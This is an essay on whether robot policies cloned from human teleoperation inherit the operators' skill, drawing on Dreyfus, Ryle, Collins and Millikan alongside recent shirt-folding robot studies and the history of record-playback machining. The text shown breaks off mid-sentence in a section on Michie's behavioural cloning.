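# Whether robot policies copied from human teleoperation inherit the operators' skillful coping

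## Skillful coping, teleoperation and cloned policies

Many robots now learn manual work by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands. A neural network then learns from these recordings to give similar commands by itself. Whether the network also acquires the person's skill is partly an engineering question and partly a philosophical one, because the answer depends on what a skill is.

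*Unfolding Robotics* (2026), from the open-source machine-learning company Hugging Face, describes how operators taught robot arms to fold T-shirts. The operators strapped their wrists to two small 3D-printed arms and folded shirts by moving these arms, which two larger robot arms copied joint by joint. Over several weeks they recorded 5,688 episodes, about 131 hours, with more than 25 different shirts. The best resulting system, which folds without an operator, succeeded in all ten attempts that began with a shirt laid flat, at about 41 seconds each, and in eight of the ten that began with a crumpled one, at about 96 seconds each.

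It is unclear whether the robot knows how to fold a shirt in anything like the way the operators do, although someone watching it work would probably say that it knows how.

### Skillful coping

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at Berkeley, used the term "skillful coping" for fluent, unreflective action in which a person responds directly to what the situation requires. He took the idea from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a mid-twentieth-century French philosopher who worked in phenomenology, the study of experience as people live through it.

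*Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) explains skillful coping through the stages an adult goes through in learning to drive. A novice follows a rule, such as shifting gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. With some practice, the learner starts to go by the sound of the engine, which no rule captures very well. The competent driver has too much to attend to, so picks a plan and worries about whether it was the right one. The proficient driver comes to a wet curve and sees at once that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or just ease off. The expert lifts off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount without having to decide, and may not notice having done it.

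On this account, experience has taught the expert driver to distinguish situations more and more finely, until each kind of situation draws its own response. Dreyfus calls this pull a solicitation. The driver hasn't memorized a longer list of rules or a stock of past curves to compare with the present one. Similarly, someone who folds a lot of laundry feels drawn to pull a particular corner of a half-flattened shirt, where other people see only a heap of cloth.

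The intentional arc is Merleau-Ponty's name for the loop by which acquired skill changes how the world looks and what a person feels drawn to do. In *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus describes it as a "feedback loop between the embodied agent and the perceptual world". Practice changes what stands out to a person, who responds to it and, when the result is unsatisfactory, learns to draw a finer distinction next time. The loop depends on the learner's own successes and failures, and Dreyfus insists that the learner has to care about them.

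Maximal grip is the tendency of a skilled body to move toward the best hold on its situation. Merleau-Ponty's example is a picture in a gallery, where visitors drift toward the distance from which it looks best without measuring anything. Dreyfus's example is a tennis swing. A beginner tries to keep the racket perpendicular to the court. An expert in the middle of a good game feels the arm go up into place, and experiences any departure from the right position as a "tension" that the next movement relieves. The expert couldn't say what the right position is, and can only sense getting closer to it or further away. This matters for robots because such a tendency should also produce a sensible movement from a bad starting position, such as after a stumble or a gust of wind.

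Intentionality is being directed at something, as a belief or a wish is. In motor intentionality, the body is directed toward a task without a prior plan. Dreyfus quotes Merleau-Ponty's line that "to move one's body is to aim at things through it". He contrasts this with John Searle's view that a movement is an action only if an intention in the person's mind causes it. Dreyfus agrees that actions have conditions under which they succeed, but denies that a skilled person must have those conditions in mind. He borrows Merleau-Ponty's analogy of a soap film, which pulls itself into a sphere through local forces alone, with no picture of a sphere to guide it.

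### From the operator's hands to a policy

Teleoperation means controlling a robot in real time from a distance. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, the manual for the software behind the shirt-folding project, describes the method in four steps: teleoperate, record, train, and deploy.

The operator first needs a control device, which may be a leader arm (a copy of the robot's arm that the operator moves by hand), a glove, a virtual-reality headset or a joystick. Hugging Face started with full-size leader arms, found them too heavy for quick movements, and replaced them with small ones that cost about 120 euros each.

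Software then converts the operator's movements into robot movements. With a leader arm this is nearly trivial, since the angle of each leader joint becomes the target for the matching joint on the robot. A handheld controller specifies only where the gripper should be, so the software must work out joint angles that put it there, and the elbow may end up somewhere the operator never chose.

While the operator works, the computer logs pairs of observation and action. Hugging Face's system did this 30 times a second. Each observation held three camera images and 16 numbers, which gave the current positions of seven joints and a gripper on each arm. Each action held 16 target values. An average episode comes to about 2,500 pairs. The log does not record touch, force, or what the operator was trying to do at that moment.

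Training turns the log into a policy, which is a function from what a robot senses to what it does next. The usual method is behavior cloning: supervised learning in which the policy has to predict the demonstrator's action from the recorded observation. (The demonstrator is the person whose actions are in the data.) Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, state the objective in a form that simplifies to

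$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}\left(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of recordings, $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the short run of actions that followed it, and $\theta$ is the adjustable parameters of the policy $\pi_\theta$. Training chooses the parameters that make the recorded actions as probable as possible, given what the robot sensed when the demonstrator took them. The full version also conditions on recent observations and on a prompt, such as a written instruction. The formula has no term for whether the shirt ended up folded, so folding affects training only because the people in the recordings were folding.

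If one operator takes a sleeve by the cuff and another takes it at the shoulder, a network that minimizes its distance from both may reach for a point in between and fail to get a useful grip. Newer policies avoid this by starting from random numbers and refining them, over several passes, into one plausible sequence of actions, so that they settle on the cuff or the shoulder. *ALOHA Unleashed* (Zhao, Tompson and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on hanging up a messy shirt and reported 70 percent success with refinement and 25 percent with plain distance-minimizing.

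The policy then runs without the operator. It receives live images and joint positions, produces roughly the next second of movement, and repeats. The policy's movements, no longer the operator's, now determine what the cameras capture next, so a small error can lead to a scene unlike any in the data, and from there to larger errors.

A cloned policy is one trained by behavior cloning alone, with no later correction or practice. Hugging Face's best shirt-folding policy doesn't qualify, because its training included corrections from people who took over when a policy got stuck. Two pretrained models that the team trained on all the recordings, without these additions, succeeded in 40 and 20 percent of attempts, and neither folded any crumpled shirts. To reach 90 percent, the team also selected and newly recorded 1,200 episodes with a consistent technique, and gave more weight to moments at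 which a scoring model detected progress. Hugging Face gives most of the credit to the cleaner data, but its results look more mixed. A run with the cleaner data and no weighting reached only 40 percent, and success rose sharply when the team combined the cleaner data and weighting with a different way of encoding the actions. It is hard to separate the effects more exactly with only 20 attempts per run, and the team never tested the corrections separately.

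Hugging Face found that operators' first episodes were slow and full of failed attempts, and that they got much better over hours of practice, which resembles Dreyfus's account of the learner driver. The operators could presumably already fold a shirt by hand. On the job they learned to cope with cloth through a pair of grippers they couldn't feel with, and if the policy inherits any of their skills, it is that one.

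Many people now develop skill at teleoperation as part of their jobs. Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day at the San Francisco startup Encord using a robot to pour the same cup of coffee. "It becomes second nature after a while," he told the paper. Encord charges clients up to $1,000 for an hour of such data. In China the government pays for much of the work. El Español's *Así quiere China ganar la carrera robótica* (2026) describes a training center of more than 10,000 square meters outside Beijing, where operators use joysticks, headsets and exoskeletons to take humanoid robots through folding, ironing and table-wiping hundreds of times a day. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, calls teleoperation historically one of the most common ways of making robot data and says it "remains widely used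 today". Its main advantage is that the recordings come from the same robot that will use them, but every hour takes up both a robot and a person, which makes cost the main drawback.

That cost has encouraged alternatives to teleoperation. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* lists video of people at work, gloves and exoskeletons that make a person move in a robot-like way, and practice in simulation. Video provides by far the most data. According to WTOP News' *Grabar tus tareas domésticas podría entrenar a los mayordomos androides del futuro* (2026), about 4,000 people in 71 countries film their own chores for the company Micro1 and send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks has 3,500 hours in total, according to Understanding AI.

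Developers can also combine teleoperated recordings with first-person video of people, as Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) did for a humanoid in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*. On the project's page, *EgoHumanoid*, OpenDriveLab claims a 51 percent improvement over robot data alone. A person filmed doing the dishes is using an ordinary skill with their own hands, unlike a teleoperator, but the video contains no robot commands and, as the Los Angeles Times notes, doesn't capture force or grip.

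### What "inherit" could mean

Someone who says that a policy has inherited its demonstrators' coping could mean any of four things.

1. Movements: the copy reproduces what the demonstrators did.
2. Disposition: the copy reproduces their readiness to respond, including to disturbances that no demonstration contained.
3. Concern: situations matter to the copy as they mattered to the demonstrators.
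4. Pedigree: the copy's movements count as skilled because of where they came from.

Copied movements can easily be mistaken for a copied disposition. The shirt-hanging policy that Zhao and colleagues trained in 2024 is a useful example because it was cloned from 8,658 shirt demonstrations, with no other training specific to the task. In 20 trials each, it hung up 75 percent of shirts that started flat and centered and 70 percent of those that started rotated or crumpled. Sometimes a shirt fell off the hanger and the policy put it back on. This may simply be another movement copied from the recordings, even though it looks like maximal grip, because the operators had also dropped things and tried again. Zhao and colleagues suspect that imperfect demonstrations may be worth keeping because they include such recoveries.

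The policy usually failed when a shirt lay face down or the wrong way round, which never happened in the training data. Any of the operators would presumably have turned it over. But the policy handled a gray, long-sleeved men's shirt after training only on short-sleeved children's shirts in a few other colors. It seems to have generalized much better across the appearance of shirts than across the actions they might require. Dreyfus had expected roughly this kind of trouble, arguing that a network without a human body may not group situations as people do.

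So a test of disposition has to use disturbances that are missing from the recordings, which means testers need to know what the recordings contain. Knowing this is getting harder as datasets grow. Ai and colleagues admit that their dataset is so large and varied that they can't say definitively which tasks the policy has never seen.

In one of their own tests, π0.7 folded shirts on a pair of large industrial arms for which they had collected no laundry data. It succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for ten expert teleoperators who averaged 375 hours of experience but had never folded shirts on those arms. Operators of the smaller robots in the training data often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the large arms the policy brought the gripper straight down, which suits their geometry better. Replaying recorded movements can't explain this change,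 so it is decent evidence that the policy learned something more general. It is weaker evidence that the policy learned it from people, because the training data also included robots' autonomous attempts. Some of these came from earlier models trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to higher reward more likely.

It is harder to tell whether a policy inherits the operator's concern. Dreyfus's learners are elated when a plan works and feel their mistakes in the pit of the stomach, and he thinks nobody gets beyond competence without that involvement. Something is at stake for an operator, whether they want a neat fold or just want the shift to be over. As far as the training objective goes, a policy can match every recorded action without anything being at stake for it. Dreyfus describes coping by how it feels to the person doing it, and some hold that coping is a matter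 of experience, which behavior cannot settle. If they are right, even a robot that recovered from every disturbance would leave the question of concern open.

Pedigree, meaning that the behavior was copied from a skilled person, is much easier to acquire. A player-piano roll made from a pianist's performance produces skilled playing in a perfectly good sense, although the piano can't adjust when a key sticks. Any policy cloned from good operators is skilled in the same sense, even if it fails on the next shirt. A buyer therefore can't use pedigree to predict how the robot will do with that shirt.

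## Philosophical arguments about copying a skill from its outputs

Most of the philosophical arguments about machine skill are older than today's robot policies. They usually concern programs that follow rules or small neural networks, so they need some adjustment before they apply to a cloned policy.

Suppose a skilled person has used teleoperation to do two tasks many times, and a company has trained a policy on the recordings. The first task is spraying a flat panel with paint. The second is helping a frail person into a coat, which means holding the coat at the right height and guiding in an arm that no longer bends very far.

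### Generalizing as people do

A network handles inputs that were not in its training data by treating them like inputs that were. Dreyfus expected trouble here, because everything resembles everything else in an indefinitely large number of ways. A white shirt resembles both a blue shirt and a white pillowcase. If a network trained on white shirts goes on to fold white pillowcases and leave blue shirts alone, its designers will say that it failed to generalize, but they could equally well say that it had been sorting things by color all along. Dreyfus writes that one might think of this as "an alien sort of intelligence", but a network that sorts things so differently from us won't learn our skills.

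His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn a human skill from examples, a network has to group situations as people do.
2. The examples do not settle which grouping is the right one.
3. People arrive at much the same grouping because they share a brain structure, a body that determines what they run into and how often, and a sense of what counts as a satisfying result.
4. A network without a body or feelings shares almost none of this.
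5. So it is very unlikely to learn our skills.

This is an argument about disposition.

Premise 4 fits the networks of 2002 better than it fits a robot. Dreyfus complained of networks with no up or down, no front or back, and no preferred way of moving, and a pair of arms bolted to a table has all of these. Teleoperation also supplies part of what premise 3 asks for. Operators decide what the robot reaches for, so collars and cuffs turn up in the data far more often than the middle of the back does. (Training usually shuffles the recordings, which destroys the order in which a person would have met these things, but not how often.)

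*Glamour muscles* (2023) objects that having a body isn't the same as being embodied, since machines still depend on some outside process to specify which factors are relevant. This fairly describes cloning, where the operator is the outside process, but it doesn't settle whether an operator can pass on a sense of relevance by example.

The third item in premise 3 is harder to supply, because training only compares a cloned policy's output with the operator's action. But Dreyfus claims only that the odds are against such a network, so evidence can bear on his claim. The shirt-hanging policy's success with a men's shirt suggests that useful generalization needs less of a shared life than he thought, though its trouble with face-down shirts supports his view.

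### Needs and stakes

By 2007 Dreyfus thought a machine needed more than the right groupings. He admired the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how a rabbit learns smells. In the model, a hungry rabbit sniffs until it finds food, and its neural connections then strengthen according to how well the food satisfied its hunger. The next carrot smells like something to eat because of that history. Dreyfus concluded that to act intelligently in our world, a machine would need a detailed model of a body like ours as well as a good model of the brain. The modeled body would need similar needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background, because these make things significant to us.

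The philosopher John Haugeland made a related point more bluntly when he said that "computers don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, explains the remark by saying that computers have no sense of self, and so no sense of an experience diminishing or enlarging that self. Enactive philosophers, who explain the mind through a living thing's efforts to keep itself going, look for the source of caring in life itself. *Genitum, Non Factum* compares a jellyfish pulsing with a farmer planting crops. On this view, both activities make sense because they help the organism survive.

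Put together, the argument is:

1. Coping means responding to what a situation calls for.
2. A situation calls for something only from a being to whom the outcome matters.
3. Nothing matters to a cloned policy, which has no needs and no life to maintain.
4. So a cloned policy doesn't cope, however well it performs.

Rouse's *Coping with Intentionality*, which explains Dreyfus's views, supports premise 2 with an example. A softball player follows a fly ball and a runner at third base but barely notices an airplane overhead or a brawl in the stands, although both are bigger and louder. The ball stands out because the player has something at stake in the game.

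The conclusion denies that the policy has inherited the operator's concern. Depending on how one reads it, it may also imply something about the policy's behavior. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a Eurozine interview, Haugeland separates two complaints about early language-processing programs. He complained that they failed, and wanted to explain why, whereas John Searle complained that they wouldn't have understood anything even if they had worked beautifully.

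If the argument from stakes is like Searle's, no robot's performance could count as evidence against it, and a nursing home can't use it to predict how well a robot will help people put on coats. If it is like Haugeland's, the lack of stakes should cause failures that testers can look for. For instance, a policy might keep pulling on a sleeve after the wearer winced, because nothing in its training made the wince matter.

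The second reading is more useful, but it faces a difficulty. An operator's concern leaves traces in the recordings. Someone who cares about a neat fold goes back and straightens a crooked sleeve, and a policy trained on those recordings may straighten sleeves too. It could acquire a good deal of the behavior that concern produces without having any concern itself. (Whether reward gives a robot something at stake is a further question, and cloning involves no reward.)

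Lowney (2026) comes close to this position in *The Rise of the Machine*. He thinks neural networks may model bodily know-how well, but he follows the philosopher Michael Polanyi in treating machines as contrivances, which have meaning only in relation to our purposes. Living things have purposes of their own, and some differences matter to them.

### Actions that vary with their social setting

In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), the sociologist of science Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch divided human actions into two kinds. People try, or are content, to perform mimeomorphic actions the same way each time, while the right way to perform polimorphic actions depends on the social setting. According to the software-testing site DevelopSense, their example of the first kind is a golf swing, and conversation is the standard example of the second. "Poli" is a pun on the Greek words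 for "many" and "city".

Their case against machines goes like this:

1. Copying the visible behavior reproduces an action only if the same behavior is right each time.
2. In a polimorphic action, the right behavior changes with the social context.
3. Only someone who has lived in the society concerned can keep up with these changes.
4. No machine has done so.
5. So machines can copy mimeomorphic actions but not polimorphic ones.

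*Ways of going on: an analysis of skill applied to medical practice* adds that some mimeomorphic actions are also too physically complicated for machines. When a robot fails to handle a crumpled shirt, the cause may therefore be the physical complexity of the task rather than the robot's lack of participation in social life.

The argument bears on disposition, since it denies that a copy will be ready to act differently when the setting changes. But premise 1 describes a machine that repeats a recorded movement, and a cloned policy doesn't work that way. Its behavior can vary with the setting if the observations capture the setting and the recordings are varied enough. A policy that has never lived among people might still learn that a helper waits when someone starts on a button for themselves, but it couldn't learn that this person's husband always used to hold the coat unless somebody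 put that into the data.

Driving is a useful test because it mixes the two kinds of action. DevelopSense counts changing gear as mimeomorphic, but not merging into traffic or knowing when to break the letter of a traffic law while keeping to its spirit. Lowney notes that although Dreyfus and Collins both said computers would never drive, self-driving cars now get through traffic to their destinations. He doesn't take this to refute them, because he thinks they were right that the skills involved are special. But it does seem to refute their prediction, and it makes premise 3 look doubtful as a claim about performance.

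The half of the distinction that favors machines also has a problem. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues that Collins confuses a task with someone's knowledge of how to do it. A skilled typist, a beginner hunting for each key and a typing machine can all produce the same page, but only the first two know anything about typing, and they know it in different ways. If this is right, a perfectly sprayed panel shows that the recordings were enough for the robot to spray that panel, but not that it has acquired the painter's know-how.

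### Skill as a many-sided disposition

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle would probably have been suspicious of that last claim. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argued against the idea that skilled action needs a second, hidden performance in the mind to direct it. He considered knowing how to do something a disposition, like the brittleness of glass. Glass shows its brittleness only by breaking when something hits it, but someone who knows how to shoot can show it in any number of ways, such as allowing for wind, judging distance, or spotting another marksman's mistake.

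The simplest argument for inheritance starts from the premise that a skill is nothing more than a many-sided disposition to act well in an open-ended range of circumstances. A copy could have the same disposition whatever it was made of, and if it did, it would have the skill. People already reason this way about simpler abilities. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* observes that we all speak of calculators as adding and subtracting, and we say so because of what they do.

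The argument is valid, but it applies only to copies that have the whole disposition, and it gives no reason to think that cloning produces them. A player piano, for example, reproduces a performance but fails Ryle's test as soon as a key sticks. Calculators are also a rather easy case, because whether a sum is correct doesn't depend on the surroundings.

Ryle set a further condition that counts against a cloned policy. He thought that in mere habit each performance is a replica of the last, whereas in intelligent practice each performance modifies the next, so the person is still learning. A cloned policy stops changing when its training ends. It may move differently for every shirt it handles, but it doesn't learn from any of them, so by Ryle's standard it has something between a habit and a skill.

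The condition may be too strict, because a pianist whose amnesia prevented any further improvement would still know how to play the piano. It seems better to say that people usually get a many-sided disposition by learning from their own performances, and that a policy that doesn't learn this way would have to get the same range from the variety in its recordings.

### Learning without rules

Dreyfus was fairly sympathetic to trained networks, although he is often remembered as an opponent of artificial intelligence. He mainly objected to the idea that expertise consists of rules and stored facts. In a trained network, past experience changes the strengths of the connections, so the network can respond to a new case without looking up an old one. He thought this captured important features of the intentional arc.

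One can turn his sympathy into an argument for inheritance. Experts can't state their skill as rules, so nobody can program it that way. But a network learns from examples, so it may be able to acquire from an expert's behavior what the expert can't put into words. Donald Michie had the same hope in his early attempts to extract unspoken skill from records of people at work. If the argument works, it supports inheritance of disposition.

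*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) applies this reasoning to robots. It discusses Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese story who guides his knife between the bones of an ox. It argues that no one could list rules for every combination of wrist angle, force and resistance, because separate rules cannot fully capture a skill whose parts all vary together. The paper credits recent progress in robot dexterity to reinforcement learning and imitation learning, which it says let robots learn through extensive trial and error.

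That description fits reinforcement learning but not behavior cloning, in which the robot tries nothing during training. Cook Ding developed his intentional arc by cutting up oxen himself, whereas a cloned policy gets only the results of someone else's practice. Lowney's comparison between networks and martial artists fits cloning poorly for a similar reason. He likens the way a training algorithm adjusts a network to a brown belt finally working out how to put hip power into a punch after months of trying to follow instructions. In cloning, the algorithm corrects the network's predictions against a recording, without the robot trying the movement and learning from the result.

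So the argument removes an objection that defeated rule-based programs, but it doesn't show whether the examples contain enough information to rebuild the skill.

### Apprentices

People also begin by copying. *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts* quotes Polanyi's claim that an apprentice who watches and emulates a master "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art". In *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance* (Nautilus, 2016), the former AI researcher David Chapman says that people learn mainly by imitation and apprenticeship. Most dancers, for example, learn by dancing with someone better.

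The resulting argument has three steps:

1. Apprentices acquire real skill by a process that starts with copying what a master visibly does.
2. A cloned policy also copies what a skilled person does.
3. So the fact that a policy learned by copying is no reason to deny that it has the skill.

This argument seems right as far as it goes, and it rebuts the claim that copied behavior is always fake. It addresses disposition and perhaps pedigree. But the apprentice copies with a body much like the master's and then practices. A trainee painter who moves the gun too slowly sees the paint run, hears about it from the boss and moves faster on the next door. Rouse stresses that drilled movements become a skill only when the learner has absorbed them into a fluid response to the situation. He reads Dreyfus as holding that someone who still follows the specified steps one by one is incompetent.

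Chapman distinguishes learning, which suggests that one can finish, from development, which goes on indefinitely. Cloning is learning in his sense.

A teleoperated robot has one advantage over an apprentice because it receives commands for its own joints. An apprentice sees the master's arm from outside and has to work out how to move their own. This advantage may explain why cloning gets as far as it does without practice. It also means that the policy may have learned the movement without having to learn its purpose, which an apprentice usually discovers when the first attempt goes wrong.

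### Inherited functions

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed a theory of what things are for in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). The theory offers the most exact sense in which a copy could inherit something from a skilled person. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because only the pumping of earlier hearts helps explain why hearts exist today.

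Simplified to fit the present case, the theory says that a movement $m$ made by a policy has the function $F$ if

1. $m$ copies certain earlier movements, so that it would have been different if they had been different,
2. those earlier movements achieved $F$, and
3. their achieving $F$ helps to explain why anyone copied them.

A policy grips a shirt by the cuff because the operators did, and it would have gripped the shoulder if they had. The operators' grip helped to fold the shirts, and the developers kept the recordings because the shirts ended up folded. All three conditions hold, so the policy's grip is for folding shirts in the same sense that a heart is for pumping blood. The policy inherits this function through copying, and with it a standard that it can fail to meet. If it drops the shirt, it has malfunctioned rather than merely done something else.

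However, a thing can have a function it can't perform. A diseased heart that can't pump blood still has the function of pumping it. Millikan's theory therefore can't show that a policy has the operator's ability, and it isn't meant to.

Whether a movement meets the third condition also depends on how developers choose their data. If an operator habitually hovers over the cup before picking it up, the policy may hover too. The hovering achieves nothing and nobody kept the recordings because of it, so, like the heart's thump, it has no function. If a company trains on everything its operators record, good and bad, it is doubtful that even the useful movements meet the condition. Hugging Face's practice of selecting episodes and giving weight to moments of progress fits the theory much better.

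A skeptic might add that the policy would have a function anyway because its makers intend it to fold shirts, just as a new kind of corkscrew is for opening bottles although it has no ancestors. Millikan also allows for such functions. So a policy can have a function without descending from a skilled operator, but that descent explains how details the developers never thought about, such as the angle of the grip, can have functions. Philosophers can make a similar argument about whether a language model's words inherit their reference from ours.

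### The movement and the mechanism

Millikan's examples also help clarify what cloning copies. A child inherits genes that build a new heart with the same working parts as a parent's, but the heart is not copied directly from the parent's as a photocopy is from a page. A handshake, by contrast, spreads when one person sees another do it and produces a similar movement with whatever muscles and nerves they already have.

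Behavior cloning trains a network to produce movements similar to the operator's from the same observations. The operator's movements came from a brain, a sense of touch and years of handling cloth. The network has none of these, so it produces the movements by a different mechanism. Two mechanisms can respond the same way to every recorded observation but differ on the next one. A formal proof shows that even perfect demonstrations needn't determine how to recover from a mistake.

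*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* discusses a case from Collins's research that shows how far this kind of copying can go. In the 1970s, Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. One electrical lead at the top of the device had to be short because its inductance mattered. Scientists who copied existing lasers inherited the short lead, and their lasers worked, without the scientists necessarily knowing that its length was important. Possibly nobody knew. But someone who didn't know would have had no reason to keep the lead short when rearranging the parts.

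A policy could share the operators' disposition even if its mechanism is different, just as planes and birds both fly. A network that has to predict skilled behavior across thousands of different shirts may do so most easily by becoming sensitive to whatever the operators were sensitive to. More varied recordings leave fewer shortcuts that would work without that sensitivity. The policy that changed its gripper angle to suit larger arms may be an example of a network acquiring it.

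It is difficult to tell from successful performances alone which has happened. *Position* (2026) takes a strong view of a related problem. Its subtitle states that vision-language-action models (large policies that turn images and instructions into robot actions) "cannot be verified to perform physical reasoning". Skill may be easier to verify, because if Ryle is right, it is enough to test the disposition widely without identifying the mechanism.

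### A panel and a coat

Spraying a panel seems ideal for copying because it is among the most mimeomorphic kinds of work. Collins lists paint sprayers, along with neural nets, among the things for which "mechanism" is a better word than "tacit knowledge" (knowledge that people don't or can't put into words). Industry already copies spraying without a learned policy. Woodworking Network's *Robots that learn* describes a finishing robot that a painter programs by holding the spray gun on the end of its arm and going through the job. The robot records the trigger, position and speed, then plays back exactly what the painter did.

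But the arm movement may be the least skilled part of the job. *Painting Robots* (2022) remarks that anyone can wave their arms and pull a trigger. Highly skilled painters differ from unskilled ones in knowing how to configure the applicator, coordinate the trigger with the motion and manage the process. A dozen or more interrelated factors can affect the result, and capable engineers have sprayed hundreds or thousands of test panels to find the right settings for a robot. If a painter thins the paint on a cold morning before picking up the controls, the recording captures a good stroke but omits the decision that made it work.

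A cloned policy with a camera could do better than playback when a panel hangs slightly crooked, but it still couldn't thin the paint. In this task the policy can inherit the movements, their function, and a narrow disposition to adjust them. That may be all the customer wants, and few people would mind that the robot doesn't care about the panel.

Almost all of these arguments apply to helping someone into a coat. The difficulty is partly physical, because the helper feels through the cloth that the elbow has caught in the lining, and a teleoperator may not. It is also social, because the same steadying hand can be a kindness to one person and a humiliation to another who wanted to manage alone. Collins and Kusch would call the action polimorphic for this social reason. A policy could learn some of the variation from recordings of many helpers with many people, but only where the images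 show what the helpers were responding to.

Dreyfus's worry about similarity is also more serious here. A person with a sore shoulder sees a wince and a sudden stiffness in the arm as similar because both are signs of pain. A network might instead group the wince with a smile because both move the face, and nobody would notice until the robot misread someone's pain. This is a guess, and enough examples of helpers who stopped at signs of pain might prevent it.

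Under Millikan's third condition, the function of the copied movements in this task depends on which recordings the developers keep. If they keep every recording that ends with the coat on, the movements have the function of getting the coat on. If they keep only those in which the person was also comfortable, the movements have a different function, even though many of the recordings are the same. Someone has to choose which recordings to keep, and that choice is easy to miss because it looks like routine data cleaning.

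The policy lacks a human helper's concern for the person. A helper who hurts the person's shoulder will feel bad about it and be more careful tomorrow, but the policy will do neither. Epoché Magazine (2023) draws on Haugeland to argue that we have already handed grave responsibilities to algorithms that are incapable of responsibility, and it singles out medical care as a particular worry. This is a reason for some person to remain answerable for what the robot does, even if the robot never hurts anyone, but it doesn't imply that the robot must be clumsy.

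### What argument alone can settle

Philosophical argument can rule out some inferences about whether a policy has its operators' ability. The fact that it learned by copying them doesn't show that it has the ability or that it lacks it. A mechanism unlike a brain doesn't show that it lacks the ability either.

Whether a policy shares an operator's concern depends mostly on whether concern requires feelings or a life to maintain. Someone who thinks coping requires that kind of concern can already say that a cloned policy doesn't cope, but shouldn't expect the word "coping" to help them predict what the policy will do.

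The question about disposition is different because the arguments about it depend on facts that reasoning alone can't establish. Dreyfus's case depends on how a network groups situations, and the case built on Ryle depends on how widely the copied disposition extends. The comparison with apprentices depends on how much of a skill comes from watching and how much from practice. The answer probably differs between panels and coats.

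## Early machines that copied skilled operators, 1946 to 1998

Engineers copied skilled operators decades before robots learned from camera images. Their reports usually describe one machine and at most three operators, so they read more like case histories than experiments. But several give enough detail to tell which parts of a machine's behavior came from the operator and which from the engineer who built the copy.

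### Record-playback

In 1946 and 1947, General Electric engineers in Schenectady, New York, developed a way of automating machine tools that became known as record-playback. The machine recorded the movements on tape while a machinist cut the first part, then replayed the tape to cut more parts.

Playback differs from a policy in what determines the next movement:

$$\text{playback: } a_t = \hat{a}_t \qquad\qquad \text{policy: } a_t = \pi(o_t)$$

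Here $\hat{a}_t$ is the movement the machinist made $t$ seconds into the recording, and $o_t$ is what the machine senses at that moment. During playback, the machine's movement depends only on $t$, not on $o_t$. Suppose the machinist hears the tool chatter on a hard spot in the metal and slows down. The tape records that the machinist slowed down, but not why. If the hard spot in the next block is an inch further along, the machine will slow down too early and then hit the hard metal at full speed.

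Record-playback copies the operator's movements but none of the operator's dispositions. A shop can work around this by clamping identical blanks in the same position every time, which makes the cutting what Collins and Kusch call a mimeomorphic action, one that can be reproduced by repeating the same movements.

The historian David Noble, in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, treats record-playback as part of a struggle over who controlled the factory. In a sense, the method multiplied the machinist's skill, since the know-how behind every part came from the person who had cut the first one. Management at General Electric, which had just been through the largest strike in its history, saw the continued need for machinists to make the recordings as a defect.

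"Multiplied" seems to describe the output but not the ability. One good afternoon's work by a machinist could produce hundreds of parts, but the machine still could not cut a new kind of part, which only the machinist could do.

Industry mostly chose numerical control instead, in which programmers describe a part's shape mathematically and software converts the description into cutting commands. Noble argues in *Forces of Production* that companies rejected equally promising methods because they left skilled workers in control of production. He also says the developers at the US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the software to be trivial because they didn't know how much tacit knowledge machinists used. Development alone cost the military $62 million, and the poor results eventually led to a digital form of record-playback.

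His critics mostly objected to what he said about numerical control and jobs. B. Kuttner, president of a Michigan tool-and-die systems company, wrote to The New York Review of Books in December 1984 that small job shops had embraced numerical control. He added that he had never seen the switch succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied that larger plants held most of the equipment. But he too found the deskilling argument unpersuasive and called the book a mixture of "the masterful and the overstated".

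Kuttner said that a machinist controls the planning before the cutting, including the decision about how to remove the metal to get the desired shape. This also matters for record-playback, because a tape of the cutting contains the results of that planning but not the planning itself.

### Skills that people can't describe

Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at Edinburgh, wanted to recover the rule behind an operator's movements, so that a machine could respond to a situation as the operator would. He was interested in "subcognitive" skills, which operators can demonstrate but often can't fully describe, according to Bratko's *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (1997). Suc and Bratko (1999) credit Michie with the term "behavioural cloning", although they think a researcher named Donaldson was probably the first to use the method, in 1964.

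Michie and his colleagues also hoped to learn what the operator's skill consisted of, an aim that later robotics has largely dropped. They therefore wanted clones that people could read, and usually trained decision trees rather than neural networks. A decision tree reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions.

Michie's first success came in 1969, with R. A. Chambers. A person balanced a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. A program called BOXES divided the possible states of the pole and cart into boxes, counted the person's left and right pushes in each, and then always made the push that the person had made more often in that box. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* (Michie, 1995), he quotes their explanation of why such a program could outperform its trainer. People respond inconsistently to the same situation, and one mistake can bring the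 pole down. A program that follows the person's more frequent choice leaves out the occasional mistakes.

A little arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. If a person makes the right push in some box with probability $p$, independently each time, then after an odd number $n$ of visits the majority choice is right with probability

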